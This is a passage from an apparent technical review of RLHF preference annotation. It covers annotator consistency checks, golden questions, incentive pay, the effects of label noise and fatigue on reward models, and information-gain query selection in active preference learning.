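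The ratio is a doubtful measure of inconsistency. An annotator who rates a mild privacy question 10 and a request for help with stalking 90 may have a high ratio for privacy, even if they read both prompts carefully. One who rates every privacy prompt 80 and varies their ratings of other prompts will have a low ratio.

Filtering on this ratio may therefore remove real minority views. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements. But some people may hold permissive views and judge each request on its details. The filter would then discard them and make the stricter annotators' view look like a consensus.

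Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted a person's ratio, so the filter doesn't seem to single out a recognisable social group. But people with the same moral view need not share those traits. *PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the data, reports that methods adapted to individual annotators predict ratings better than consensus-based methods, so at least some of the differences between people are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way would improve a reward model.

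### Checking annotators' work

A company can check an annotator's effort by having an expert label some of the same pairs, but *How Humans Help LLMs* explains why this takes many pairs. If the expert and a careful annotator would each prefer the first response with probability p, an annotator with effort η agrees with the expert with probability ½ + 2η(p − ½)². When p is 0.8, a fully careful annotator agrees 68% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of pairs (η = 0.8) agrees 64.4% of the time. The expert would need to label about 700 pairs for this gap to be twice the standard error of the measured rate.

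*How Humans Help LLMs* makes a similar calculation for four preference data sets, assuming an ideal expert who knows the true probabilities. Even then, three of the data sets require 100 to 500 checked pairs per annotator. If each annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's labels, and the company could reasonably pay the experts to do the labelling instead.

The paper recommends giving annotators some pairs twice and counting how often they repeat their choice. It allows for careful annotators to change their minds with probability δ/2, which makes the chance of a repeated choice

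½ + η(1 − δ)/2

If δ is 0.2, a careful annotator repeats 90% of choices, and an annotator who guesses on a fifth of pairs repeats 82%. Telling them apart by the same standard would then take about 90 duplicates.

This advantage depends on δ being small. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would imply a δ of 0.64 if everyone had been fully careful. At that value, careful annotators repeat 68% of choices and those who guess on a fifth of pairs repeat 64.4%, as in the expert example. The company again needs about 700 pairs. The participants may have been less careful, but one can't tell from the repeat rate, because it depends only on the product η(1 − δ).

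For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. Repeating 5% would add about 5% to the cost. With a δ of 0.2, 20 repeats would usually be enough to detect an annotator who guesses on most pairs, but not one who guesses on one in five.

Golden questions, which have known answers, are another check. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the data company Scale mixed in items on which several trusted annotators had agreed. These items looked just like the others at first, but became distinguishable as training changed the model's outputs.

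Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that golden questions need clear answers and should look like ordinary questions. To choose them, they take the pairs on which an existing reward model's prediction is furthest from 50%. They tried this on six data sets, including Anthropic's 2022 data on helpfulness and harmlessness. In most of them, the reward model's choice matched the recorded label for over 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

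They then tested golden questions on 90 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each person chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. For half the participants, these looked like the rest, while the other half saw the same two questions with an instruction saying which response to select. On the seven remaining pairs, people who passed the disguised questions were right 92.2% of the time, and those who failed were right 81.1% of the time. Among people given the instruction, the figures were 90.3% for those who passed and 83.3% for those who failed.

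The disguised questions therefore separated careful from careless people by 11.1 points, compared with 7.0 for the instructed ones. The difference of about 4 points is less than a third of one question out of seven, and each version had only 45 participants, so it could be due to chance.

### Paying for effort

Both groups in this experiment could earn the same bonus, half their basic payment, by answering the golden questions correctly, so the experiment can't show whether a bonus makes people more careful.

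The case for bonuses in these papers is mainly theoretical. Liu et al. and *How Humans Help LLMs* both use a principal-agent model, in which a company sets the terms of payment and the annotator chooses how hard to work. The company can't see this effort, only the results of n checks. The annotator finds each extra bit of effort harder than the last and dislikes uncertain pay. If the bonus has a pass mark, the annotator gains nothing from working harder than necessary to pass. More checks make the result more predictable, so the annotator can aim closer to the pass mark without much risk of missing it.

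*How Humans Help LLMs* calculates how quickly the company's outcome approaches the one it could achieve if it could see effort directly. With a single bonus for passing, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. If pay instead rises linearly with measured quality, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Raising n from 100 to 400 would reduce the shortfall to about 44% of its previous size with the single bonus and to 25% with linear pay. These formulas describe only how fast the shortfall shrinks, so the single bonus could still work better when there are few checks.

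The underlying model of annotators also assumes that each person's η is the same for every pair, so it doesn't account for people who skip only the difficult pairs or for any change in η over the working day.

OpenAI paid the annotators for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* by the hour rather than per comparison. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing but doesn't directly reward care, so the researchers also gave annotators feedback and dismissed the weakest performers.

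### What label errors do to a reward model

Random errors make preferences look weaker without reversing them. If annotators guess on a fifth of pairs, a response that careful readers would choose 90% of the time gets 82% of the labels, and one they would choose 60% of the time gets 58%. With enough data, a reward model can still rank the responses correctly, though the differences in score will be too small. For close pairs, the number of labels needed for the same precision rises by a factor of 1/η², where η is the share of pairs on which annotators don't guess. Guessing on a fifth of pairs therefore requires about 56% more labels.

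Guessing shrinks large score differences proportionally more than small ones, whereas a lower scale shrinks all differences in the same proportion. In the same example, guessing shrinks the score difference implied by a 60% preference by about 20%, but the one implied by a 99% preference by 54%, because even a clearly worse response gets about a tenth of the labels when annotators guess this often.

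Weak labels can still be useful. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, leaving out annotators with low agreement didn't improve the reward model, and including labels that annotators were less confident about was better than omitting them. Using the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but OpenAI usually preferred to collect single labels for more pairs.

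*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, by contrast, used only clear preferences, 291 in total, to develop and test its reward model, because people repeated their "slightly better" choices so unreliably. The model predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences correctly, but this does not show how well it would predict close choices.

*How Humans Help LLMs* cites experiments by Gao and others on summarization and dialogue, which show that large amounts of noise in preference labels can make the resulting language model worse.

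Systematic errors can reverse a preference. Suppose that annotators read 80% of pairs carefully and pick the longer response in the other 20%. If careful readers would choose the shorter response 60% of the time, the shorter response gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the labels. The reward model then learns to favour the longer response, and more labels from the same annotators reinforce that preference. Taking the majority of three labels makes the error slightly worse, because the shorter response then wins 47% of the time. If the annotators had flipped a coin instead of choosing by length, the shorter response would have received 58% of the individual labels.

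Treating differences of opinion as errors can also lead a reward model to predict a large gap in quality between two responses when annotators disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the combined HelpSteer2 scores, which run from 1 to 5. It predicted an average gap of 1.34 points when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, compared with 1.57 points when no annotator rejected the majority's choice. Training on every individual label did not solve the problem.

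They had more success with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response, which better distinguished pairs that divided annotators from pairs with high agreement. But the model learns this range from the spread of the labels, which random clicking also widens. Without repeated questions or other checks, it could treat careless annotators as people with different tastes.

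## Whether annotators tire as conjoint respondents do

Models of annotator effort usually treat each person's care as constant, although many annotators work for hours at a time. Nobody seems to have properly tested this assumption for RLHF comparisons. A limited search found no analysis that used timestamps and annotator identities to track the quality of human preference labels through a working session. The best direct evidence comes from other kinds of labelling, covers weeks rather than hours, and is contradictory.

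### Labels over weeks and months

The largest study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), found that the quality of Mechanical Turk workers' annotations stayed extremely stable over weeks or months of repeating the same short tasks. It covered nine million annotations, and workers' first five tasks were enough to predict their long-term quality. When the researchers varied the quality they required, workers above the threshold carried on as before and those below it left.

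These results are strong evidence against a gradual decline over months, but weaker evidence about fatigue within a single day. If workers start each morning fresh and tire by the afternoon, their average will stay the same from month to month.

Agreement fell steeply in a much smaller project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They practised on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, then worked through seven batches of 500. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance. With five labels, this means two students agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch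 and 68% in the last.

The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of "autopilot", meaning that the students had stopped thinking about each tweet.

But run length also depends on the mix of tweets. If labels come in random order and a share p_i of them has label i, the average run is about 1/(1 − Σp_i²). The final data set contains 520 positive, 1,445 negative and 1,489 neutral tweets, so the average run would be 1.6 tweets even without any autopilot. In a batch with 55% neutral, 40% negative and 5% positive tweets, it would be 1.9. Longer runs could therefore mean that later batches contained fewer positive tweets, or that a student had started to call more tweets neutral. Shuffling each student's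 labels within a batch would show how long the runs should be by chance.

The students got faster, but speed doesn't explain their disagreements. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch. Most of that fall came between the first and second batches, while agreement held up. Agreement dropped most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, after speed had levelled off. The students also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

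Agreement depended most on whether the students had worked at the same time. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for the 2,148 labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who worked together had similar energy levels and a similar sense of borderline cases. The university calendar may have kept them from working at the same time. They labelled the first three batches during ordinary lectures and the fifth around end-of-quarter tests, while the seventh took a month at the end of the semester.

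The students may also have discussed the tweets with each other. At nine to 20 seconds per tweet, two people whose speeds differ by 10% will be a minute apart after 30 to 70 tweets, so staying together for 901 tweets suggests some coordination. They couldn't see each other's labels, but people in the same room can discuss a difficult tweet. There is no direct evidence that they did, but if so, agreement in the early batches was artificially high, and it fell partly because they stopped talking.

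The study therefore can't isolate fatigue. Batch number, exam pressure and the time between students' labels all changed together, and no student labelled the same tweet twice, which would have shown whether they had become less consistent. Within a batch, it would help to compare tweets that different students labelled at about the same time with tweets they labelled days apart.

### People comparing texts

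The evidence on preference labels is even weaker. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven English and psychology students compared 60 pairs of short stories by language models over seven days. Each story was about 500 words long, and the students answered six questions about each pair. The median time was 5.2 minutes per pair, or roughly five hours for all 60.

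The researchers plotted how long each student spent on each pair, in order, and described the pace as stable. Four students reported no fatigue. Of the three who reported fatigue, one thought it would have changed their answers and two said "maybe".

A steady pace is weak evidence that an annotator read carefully throughout, because someone can skim from beginning to end. The fastest student took a median of 108 seconds per pair, which means reading more than 550 words a minute even if answering the questions took no time. The researchers kept this student's answers, explaining that the student was a professional reader and that leaving the answers out barely changed the results. But leaving out someone who clicked at random would also barely change the results. The seven students preferred the reasoning models' stories 55.2% of the time on average, and if one of them had clicked at random,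 the average for the other six would be about 56.1%.

The researchers did not test whether answers got worse later in the sequence. Agreement between annotators would have been a poor measure of this, because it was already close to chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07 overall) and had little room to fall.

One paper, *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025), does report hourly declines in the quality of preference labels: 0.08 among five annotators making two-way choices, 0.06 among five using a five-point scale, and 0.03 among five using the paper's own method. But these figures are too poorly documented to use, because Du does not define quality in this comparison, state how long the sessions lasted or give any margin of error. If quality means an agreement rate, a loss of 0.08 an hour would take annotators from perfect agreement to chance in just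 over six hours. With five people per group, differences between individuals could also explain the differences between methods.

### Fatigue as an assumption

Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, proposes a system that chooses who should label each item, using annotators' past accuracy, mood and tiredness. Mortágua tested it only on simulated annotators, who started with an average accuracy of about 75%. The simulation lowered their accuracy by either 2% or 4% after 50 labels and by the same amount after every further 20. At the higher rate, an average annotator would fall to around 60% after 110 labels.

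Mortágua found no measurements to base these numbers on, so he or she chose plausible guesses. The effect of mood has slightly more support. In the thesis, each extra point of mood on a ten-point scale is assumed to raise accuracy by 6%. This is a cautious reduction of the 8% gain in productivity found in experiments where people added two-digit numbers. But adding numbers is a different task from labelling, and productivity depends on speed as well as accuracy.

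The simulated annotators made fewer errors when the system took mood and fatigue into account. This is unsurprising because the system used the same fatigue rule that generated the errors. The simulation shows that such a system could be useful if annotators tire predictably, but it provides no evidence that they do.

### When many annotators shift together

Annotators may also change their standards without becoming careless. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), people rated how subjective texts were. One annotator noticed that they tended to score texts lower after several highly subjective ones in a row. This is one person's impression, but the paper cites similar order effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech.

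The layout of a task can also change the standard annotators apply. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which annotators called 40.0% of tweets offensive when they answered questions about hate speech and offensive language on one screen, but 33.8% under one of the question orders that the experimenters tried. This shows that a change in circumstances unrelated to tiredness can shift many people's labels in the same direction.

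Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain why this would be a problem for RLHF. Suppose that annotators in their normal state prefer response A with probability p₀. In some altered state, such as stress or tiredness, the probability is p₀ + δ. If a fraction f of the labels comes from people in the altered state, the share of labels for A will be

p₀ + fδ

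In one of the paper's examples, a fifth of the labels come from people in the altered state (f = 0.2) and δ is 0.15, so the shift is 0.03. If annotators would normally split evenly, A gets 53% of the labels. With 100 labels, the standard error is 5 points, so nobody would notice the shift. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is half a point, and the same 3-point shift looks like clear evidence that annotators prefer A.

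Drifts in opposite directions would cancel out, but a shared one remains even if the annotators have never met and work on different days.

Shared working conditions also make annotators' errors correlated. In a group of n people whose errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the average less precise but doesn't change the size of the shift.

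A reward model that fitted the 53% exactly would score A 0.12 higher than B, since ln(0.53/0.47) is 0.12. The next stage of training could magnify this difference. Developers usually apply a penalty of strength λ to keep the language model close to its starting point. If training reached its theoretical optimum, the odds of producing A rather than B would rise by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), or about 3.3 when λ is 0.1. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that the size of the effect in real systems is unknown. The developer might also miss the effect, because new labels from the same annotators would contain the same shift and so match the reward model's scores.

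Their own hypothesis is more about distress than ordinary tiredness. They propose that annotators under sustained strain come to prefer responses that immediately comfort and validate the user. But most public evidence of such strain comes from content moderators, and the paper doesn't measure whether anyone's preferences shift. The hypothesis most directly predicts that this preference grows as annotators see more distressing material. Outsiders can't test this because public preference data, though often timestamped, don't reliably identify annotators and usually omit breaks and time on task.

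### How the two jobs differ

Conjoint studies offer much better measurements, but their respondents do a different job.

| | Conjoint session | Preference labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | Minutes | Often hours or days |
| Material | A short table of attributes | One or more long texts |
| Standard | The respondent's own taste | Written guidelines, usually with some room for taste |
| Reward | A small payment or a prize, if anything | Wages, by the hour or by the task |
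| Practice | A warm-up question or none | Training, feedback and sometimes thousands of earlier labels |
| Repetition | The same attributes in every task | New content in nearly every question |

Counting questions understates the difference in time between conjoint surveys and annotation. Johnson and Orme's respondents answered 20 choice tasks in about five minutes. The students in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* typically spent that long on one pair of stories. There is also more to read in annotation, since thirty laptop tasks contain 180 facts, while thirty questions from Nvidia's HelpSteer3 job contain about 180,000 characters, the length of a short novel.

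However, not every annotator works for hours. Nvidia used so many annotators that each gave only about 19 to 31 judgements on average. Some probably gave far more, but a large pool can keep most people's workload low. By contrast, the three Setswana students each labelled more than 3,500 tweets. Fatigue is a more serious worry in small teams, where one tired person also contributes a larger share of the data.

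Pay could raise or lower annotators' effort. An annotator may lose the job for clicking at random, while a conjoint respondent loses little. But an annotator paid by the task earns more by hurrying, and one who needs the money may keep working when a volunteer would stop.

Guidelines can help show whether a change in answers is a mistake. A laptop buyer who starts to care more about price during a conjoint study may have learned what they want. But annotators are making a mistake if their guidelines put accuracy first and they drift towards choosing the friendlier response, and questions with known answers could reveal this. Where the guidelines leave room for taste, it is as hard as in a conjoint study to tell whether the earlier or later answers are better.

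### What probably carries over

Warm-up should happen in both settings, because annotators also have to learn the screen, the guidelines and the usual range of quality. Much of it may happen during training and never appear in the final data. Annotators could need to warm up again whenever the guidelines change or they move to a new kind of text.

Annotators probably take shortcuts too, and they can save more time by doing so. Skipping an attribute of a laptop saves a second or two, while judging a response by its first paragraph can save minutes. Conjoint respondents can learn to ignore particular rows of the table, but annotators see new content each time, so their habits are most likely to involve features that every response has, such as length, formatting and tone. Requiring annotators to give written reasons, as Nvidia did, makes it harder to skip the reading altogether, but an annotator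 can still choose the longer response and then find a reason for it.

Reliability can also stay stable while conjoint respondents or annotators change how they weigh the options, as it did in Johnson and Orme's data when brand became less important relative to price. If every annotator gradually starts to choose the longer response, they may agree with each other as much as before. It is unknown whether preference annotators change that much.

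Developers can't assume that annotators will tolerate 20 or 30 questions just because conjoint respondents do. If tolerance depends on the number of questions, the conjoint results might apply to Nvidia's average annotator. If it depends on time or the amount of reading, the results cover little more than the first few comparisons of the day, and nothing as late as the fourth hour. Annotators might well last longer than survey respondents, since they are trained, paid and free to take breaks, and Hata and colleagues found that people can keep up their quality on simple tasks for months. These are reasons to test how long annotators last, but they don't show where the limit is.

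### A test that would settle the question

A direct test would have annotators compare the same pairs of responses at different times of day. Suppose 100 annotators work for six hours on Monday and six on Tuesday, at three minutes per pair. Each sees 120 pairs a day, including 40 that appear on both days and fill the first and last hours. Ten of these appear in the first hour on both days, ten appear in the last hour on both days, ten move from the first hour on Monday to the last on Tuesday, and ten move from the last to the first. The software assigns pairs to these groups at random for each person, randomises the order within each hour, and swaps the left and right responses the second time.

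The pattern of repeated choices would then show what had changed. Suppose that a fresh annotator picks the response they favour 90% of the time, and so repeats 82% of their choices (0.9² + 0.1²). The table gives the repeat rates for three kinds of change. In the "tired" column, annotators pick their favoured response only 80% of the time in the last hour of each day. In the other two columns, they still pick it 90% of the time, but they adopt a new standard that reverses which response they favour in a tenth of pairs. They either adopt it late each day and drop it overnight, or adopt it during Monday and keep it.

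| Monday, then Tuesday | Tired late in the day | New standard late each day | New standard that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, then early | 82% | 82% | 76% |
| Late, then late | 68% | 82% | 82% |
| Early, then late | 74% | 76% | 76% |
| Late, then early | 74% | 76% | 82% |

If nothing changed, all four rates would be 82%. Comparing early answers with late ones, as Ekstromer's prediction of task 5 did, would give 74% to 76% in every column and couldn't separate the explanations. The repeats within the same part of the day can separate them, and because these repeats are all about 24 hours apart, better memory of recent pairs can't explain a gap between the early and late rates.

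With 100 annotators, each kind of repeat would have 1,000 observations. That would give about an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 82% to 77% at the 5% significance level, if the answers were independent. Answers from the same person are not entirely independent, so the researchers might need somewhat more people.

They should also log every break and assign some breaks at random. People tend to stop when they are already tired, so a log alone could make breaks look harmful. If a randomly chosen half of the annotators rested for 30 minutes before the last hour, better consistency in that half would point to fatigue. If annotators kept applying a new standard after the break, that would look more like adaptation.

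The guidelines and the models that write the responses must stay the same on both days. Otherwise, late pairs could be harder for reasons unrelated to the annotators. Researchers would also need to count the people who quit, since those who tire most may leave before the final hour.

Repeated pairs can't show whether annotators' early or late standard is better. To find out, researchers would need to have experts judge the same pairs slowly, in small batches and under the same guidelines, then check whether the early or late answers were closer to the experts' judgments. Where the guidelines leave the choice to taste, annotators could review the pairs on which they had changed their minds, with plenty of time and both earlier answers in front of them.

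## Choosing questions that are informative and easy to answer

A developer who doesn't know how long people can keep answering well can still try to ask them fewer questions. In active preference learning, software chooses each preference query (a question the system asks a person) based on the answers so far. Much of this work comes from robotics, where a robot may have only 15 or 30 queries to learn what one user wants.

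### Updating a belief about the reward

Bıyık and colleagues described each movement of a simulated car by four features: its distance from the lane centre, its speed, its heading and its distance from another car. The software can calculate these features for any movement, so it only has to learn how much weight the user gives each one.

It starts with a probability distribution over possible weight settings, which engineers call a belief. For each candidate query, it uses the logit formula to predict how a user with each plausible setting would answer. It then gives every query a score, shows the user the one with the highest score, and updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

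new belief in w ∝ P(answer | query, w) × old belief in w

Here w is one setting of the weights, and the software rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose there are only two settings, each with a probability of 50%. The first predicts a 70% chance that the user will choose movement A, and the second predicts a 30% chance. If the user chooses A, the probability of the first setting rises to 70%. If the user then answers another query with the same predictions and again chooses the movement that the first setting favors, its probability rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%.

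Real weights can take any value, so the software can't check every setting. Bıyık and colleagues drew 100 settings at random from the current belief and averaged over them. They prepared 500,000 random queries in advance and scored all of them before each question. The designer's main remaining choice is the scoring rule.

### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, scored queries by volume removal, which picks the query expected to rule out the most candidate settings. This works well if people never make mistakes, because each answer then eliminates every setting that predicted the other answer. The best query splits the settings in half, as in twenty questions.

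When answers are noisy, an answer rarely eliminates a setting completely. It multiplies each setting's probability by a number between 0 and 1, so the total falls below 1 until the software rescales it. Volume removal treats this fall as progress. If the average prediction across all settings gives option k a probability of p_k, the expected fall for K options is

volume removed = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²)

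The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. The highest possible score is therefore 1 − 1/K for K options, or 0.5 for two.

Bıyık and colleagues proved that a query whose options are all identical reaches this maximum. A user who sees the same movement twice can only choose at random, so every setting gives each option a probability of 50%. Whatever the user answers, the probability of every setting halves, and rescaling restores the old belief exactly. The software has removed half the volume without learning anything. (One line of the printed proof averages the squared probabilities instead of squaring the averages. The conclusion holds either way, but only the squared averages match the formula that the software uses.)

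Under volume removal, any query with evenly balanced average predictions scores 0.5, so other queries can tie with one whose options are identical. According to Bıyık and colleagues, volume removal has worked in practice because the search for the best query often gets stuck at a query that falls short of the maximum but happens to be more informative.

A question can be hard to answer even when its options aren't identical. Suppose a household robot considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be the user's ideal. Volume removal could lead it to ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which divides the range in half but which hardly anyone could answer reliably. If people prefer the speed closer to their ideal, asking about 2 or 8 would divide the range at the same point and be much easier to answer.

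### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed scoring queries by information gain instead. This is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights, and it equals

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. H(answer) is the entropy of the predicted answer when the software doesn't know the user's weights. H(answer | w) is the entropy that would remain if it knew the weights, w. The remaining entropy comes from noise in the user's answers, so it is high when the user would find the options about equally good.

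A query therefore scores well if the plausible settings predict different answers, each with high probability. Subtracting the remaining entropy lowers the score of near-ties, so the rule favours easy questions even though Bıyık and colleagues didn't add a separate term for ease.

The table compares the two rules for two equally likely settings, W1 and W2. Each prediction gives the chances of choosing A and B.

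| Prediction under W1 | Prediction under W2 | Volume removed | Entropy of predicted answer | Average entropy once weights are known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 bits |
| 70/30 | 30/70 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 bits |
| 95/5 | 5/95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 bits |
| 95/5 | 95/5 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 bits |

In the top three rows, A and B each have an average probability of 50%, so volume removal scores the three queries equally. But an answer to the 95/5 query raises the software's probability for one setting to 95%, while an answer to the 50/50 query doesn't change its probabilities. With only 70/30 queries, one setting would need four more answers in its favor than the other to reach at least 95%, which would take about nine queries on average.

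The last row shows that an easy query can be uninformative. Both settings predict the same confident answer, as they would for two laptops that differ only in price, so the answer doesn't help the software determine which setting is right.

Utility balance makes the options in a question about equally attractive under one assumed set of part-worths. Information gain is highest for questions where each plausible set of part-worths clearly favours one option, but the sets disagree about which option that is, so the options are balanced across the sets.

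The rules differ because of noise. If people never make mistakes, the remaining entropy is zero for every query. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) point out in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* that choosing queries by information gain is then equivalent to choosing those that eliminate the most probability.

### What greedy selection guarantees

The best sequence of queries, with a plan for every possible answer, is generally too hard to compute. Software usually works greedily instead, picking the query with the best score now without accounting for later queries.

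When all the questions are chosen in advance and answers are independent once the weights are known, information gain has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. An answer adds no more information to a long list of questions than it would to part of that list. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) shows that greedy selection then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best set of the same size.

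In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues claimed a similar guarantee for a robot that chooses each question after seeing the previous answer. They assumed a finite set of questions and ignored errors from approximating the robot's belief with samples. Under their theorem, the robot could get 90% of the information in the best sequence by asking 2.3 times as many questions. But in a longer article on the same method, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues say that information gain has no such guarantee because it isn't adaptive submodular.

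Adaptive submodularity requires that a query's expected value never rise, whatever the earlier answers were. A surprising answer can break this rule. Suppose the software gives W1 a 95% probability. Another 95/5 query then has an expected gain of only 0.17 bits, because the answer is nearly always predictable. If the user gives the unexpected answer, the two settings become equally likely, and the next 95/5 query has an expected gain of 0.71 bits.

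Volume removal has a guarantee for greedy selection, but Bıyık and colleagues note that the guarantee implies little about learning because it concerns the volume before rescaling. Ten queries with identical options would remove 99.9% of the volume without providing any information about the user.

Noise also weakens the more general theory. Golovin and colleagues report that, with noise-free answers, greedy selection needs on average at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many tests as the best plan, where p is the starting probability of the least likely hypothesis. For 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, the limit is about eight times as many. With noisy answers, greedy selection can do much worse.

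Software that chooses questions may spend some of them on differences that don't matter. Golovin and colleagues give an example with n hypotheses in which the researcher only needs to know whether one particular hypothesis is true. A single test would settle this, but a greedy search for the exact hypothesis could take n/2 tests on average. A robot could have the same problem if it asked about weights that hardly affect which movement the user likes best.

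Measuring only information about the distinction that matters can undervalue a test, because two tests may reveal little separately but a lot together. Golovin and colleagues propose scoring each test by how many important pairs of hypotheses it separates. The expected cost of this rule is at most (2 ln(1/p) + 1) times the best possible. The guarantee requires a finite list of hypotheses, including the possible errors, and a set of tests that together always settle the question.

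They also tried a faster approximation of the rule in a study that classified people according to which economic theory best described their decisions under risk. The approximation usually did better than information gain, so information gain isn't always the best choice even when the user's errors follow a known model.

### Tests with simulated and real users

Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal and information gain on four simulated tasks: controlling an abstract mathematical system, driving a car, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. For each task, they simulated 100 users, each with randomly drawn reward weights. They measured progress by the average cosine similarity between a user's true weights and samples from the software's belief about them. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they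 are at right angles.

Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning in all four tasks. It also did better in a test on three of them where the software could search all possible movements instead of a fixed list. But the simulated users followed the same kind of choice model that the software assumed, so these tests show only that the method works when its assumptions about people are correct.

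The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, especially in the early queries. Many settings are still plausible at that stage, and they confidently predict opposite answers to many queries. As the belief narrows, the remaining settings predict the same answer to most clear-cut choices, so the software may have to ask about closer ones. Errors could therefore increase later in the series even if a user never tired, as may have happened in the Dutch rail survey.

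Selecting questions by information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than selecting them at random. Much of its advantage over volume removal on this measure is due to how hard volume removal's questions are.

Bıyık and colleagues then tested the rules on people. Fifteen participants taught the simulated car and the tossing robot, and 12 taught a real Fetch robot arm. Before each exercise, participants ranked the features by importance, which was meant to make their answers more consistent. They then answered 30 queries, 15 chosen by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen them.

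After each query, participants used a seven-point scale to rate how much they agreed that the choice had been easy. They gave significantly higher ratings to queries chosen by information gain in all three tasks (p < 0.005). If this test treated every rating as independent, it overstates the evidence, because each person rated 15 queries from each rule. With information gain, participants also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart. This difference was significant for the car and the tossing robot but not for the Fetch arm.

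At the end of the car and tossing exercises, participants watched one movement per rule, based on the weights learned with that rule, and rated which better matched their preferences. They significantly preferred the movement from information gain (p < 0.05). This is the study's most useful result, since a method could make questions easy by asking about things that didn't matter.

The random order means that practice and fatigue should have affected both rules about equally. It also means that the study can't show whether either rule would tire people more if it chose every query in a session. Participants didn't answer any randomly chosen queries, so the study also doesn't show how much information gain would improve on random choice.

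In a separate study in the 2020 article, 15 people taught the Fetch arm with one demonstration and 15 queries chosen by volume removal. The software took about 45 seconds to generate each query, or about 11 minutes in total, and several participants complained about the wait. One also found it hard to understand the queries.

A demonstration can reduce the number of queries the software needs. In simulations of three tasks, one demonstration followed by 10 queries did as well as 20 to 35 queries alone. More demonstrations didn't always help. Starting with three instead of one slowed learning in the simulated Fetch task, where good demonstrations are harder to produce.

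### What "easy" leaves out

The formula for information gain treats a question as easy if the assumed choice model predicts that a person will answer it confidently. It doesn't account for how long they take to read the question or how much mental effort they need. Suppose nearly every careful reader would prefer the same one of two legal summaries, but only after spending five minutes reading both. The formula would rate this comparison as easy as an equally predictable one that took five seconds.

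A shortcut can also make an annotator's answers predictable. If an annotator always picks the longer response, a model that learns this habit will make confident predictions whenever the lengths differ. The queries will look easy, but the answers will show how the annotator saves effort. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only as well as its model of the user.

The formula also does not account for fatigue. As answers accumulate, the software updates its estimate of the user's weights, which changes the score of each query. But for any given weights, it predicts the same answer to a query whether it comes first or fiftieth. Bıyık and colleagues explicitly assume that each answer depends only on the current query and the user's weights, which rules out warm-up, fatigue and adaptation. The software can also learn a scale in the choice model, but in their version this scale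 stays constant throughout the session.

If a user tires and their scale halves, the chance that they give the expected answer to a 95/5 query falls to 81%, and the answer provides 0.31 bits instead of 0.71. Software that doesn't account for the change will still assign 95% probability to a conclusion that is right only 81% of the time. It may then rule out the correct weights too soon.

Clear-cut queries lose a smaller share of their information to this kind of noise. When the scale halves, the 95/5 query keeps 43% of its information, compared with 27% for the 70/30 query. Choosing easy questions could therefore be especially useful late in a session, but to take full advantage of this, the software would need an estimate of how the scale changes.

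### Simulated people who make mistakes

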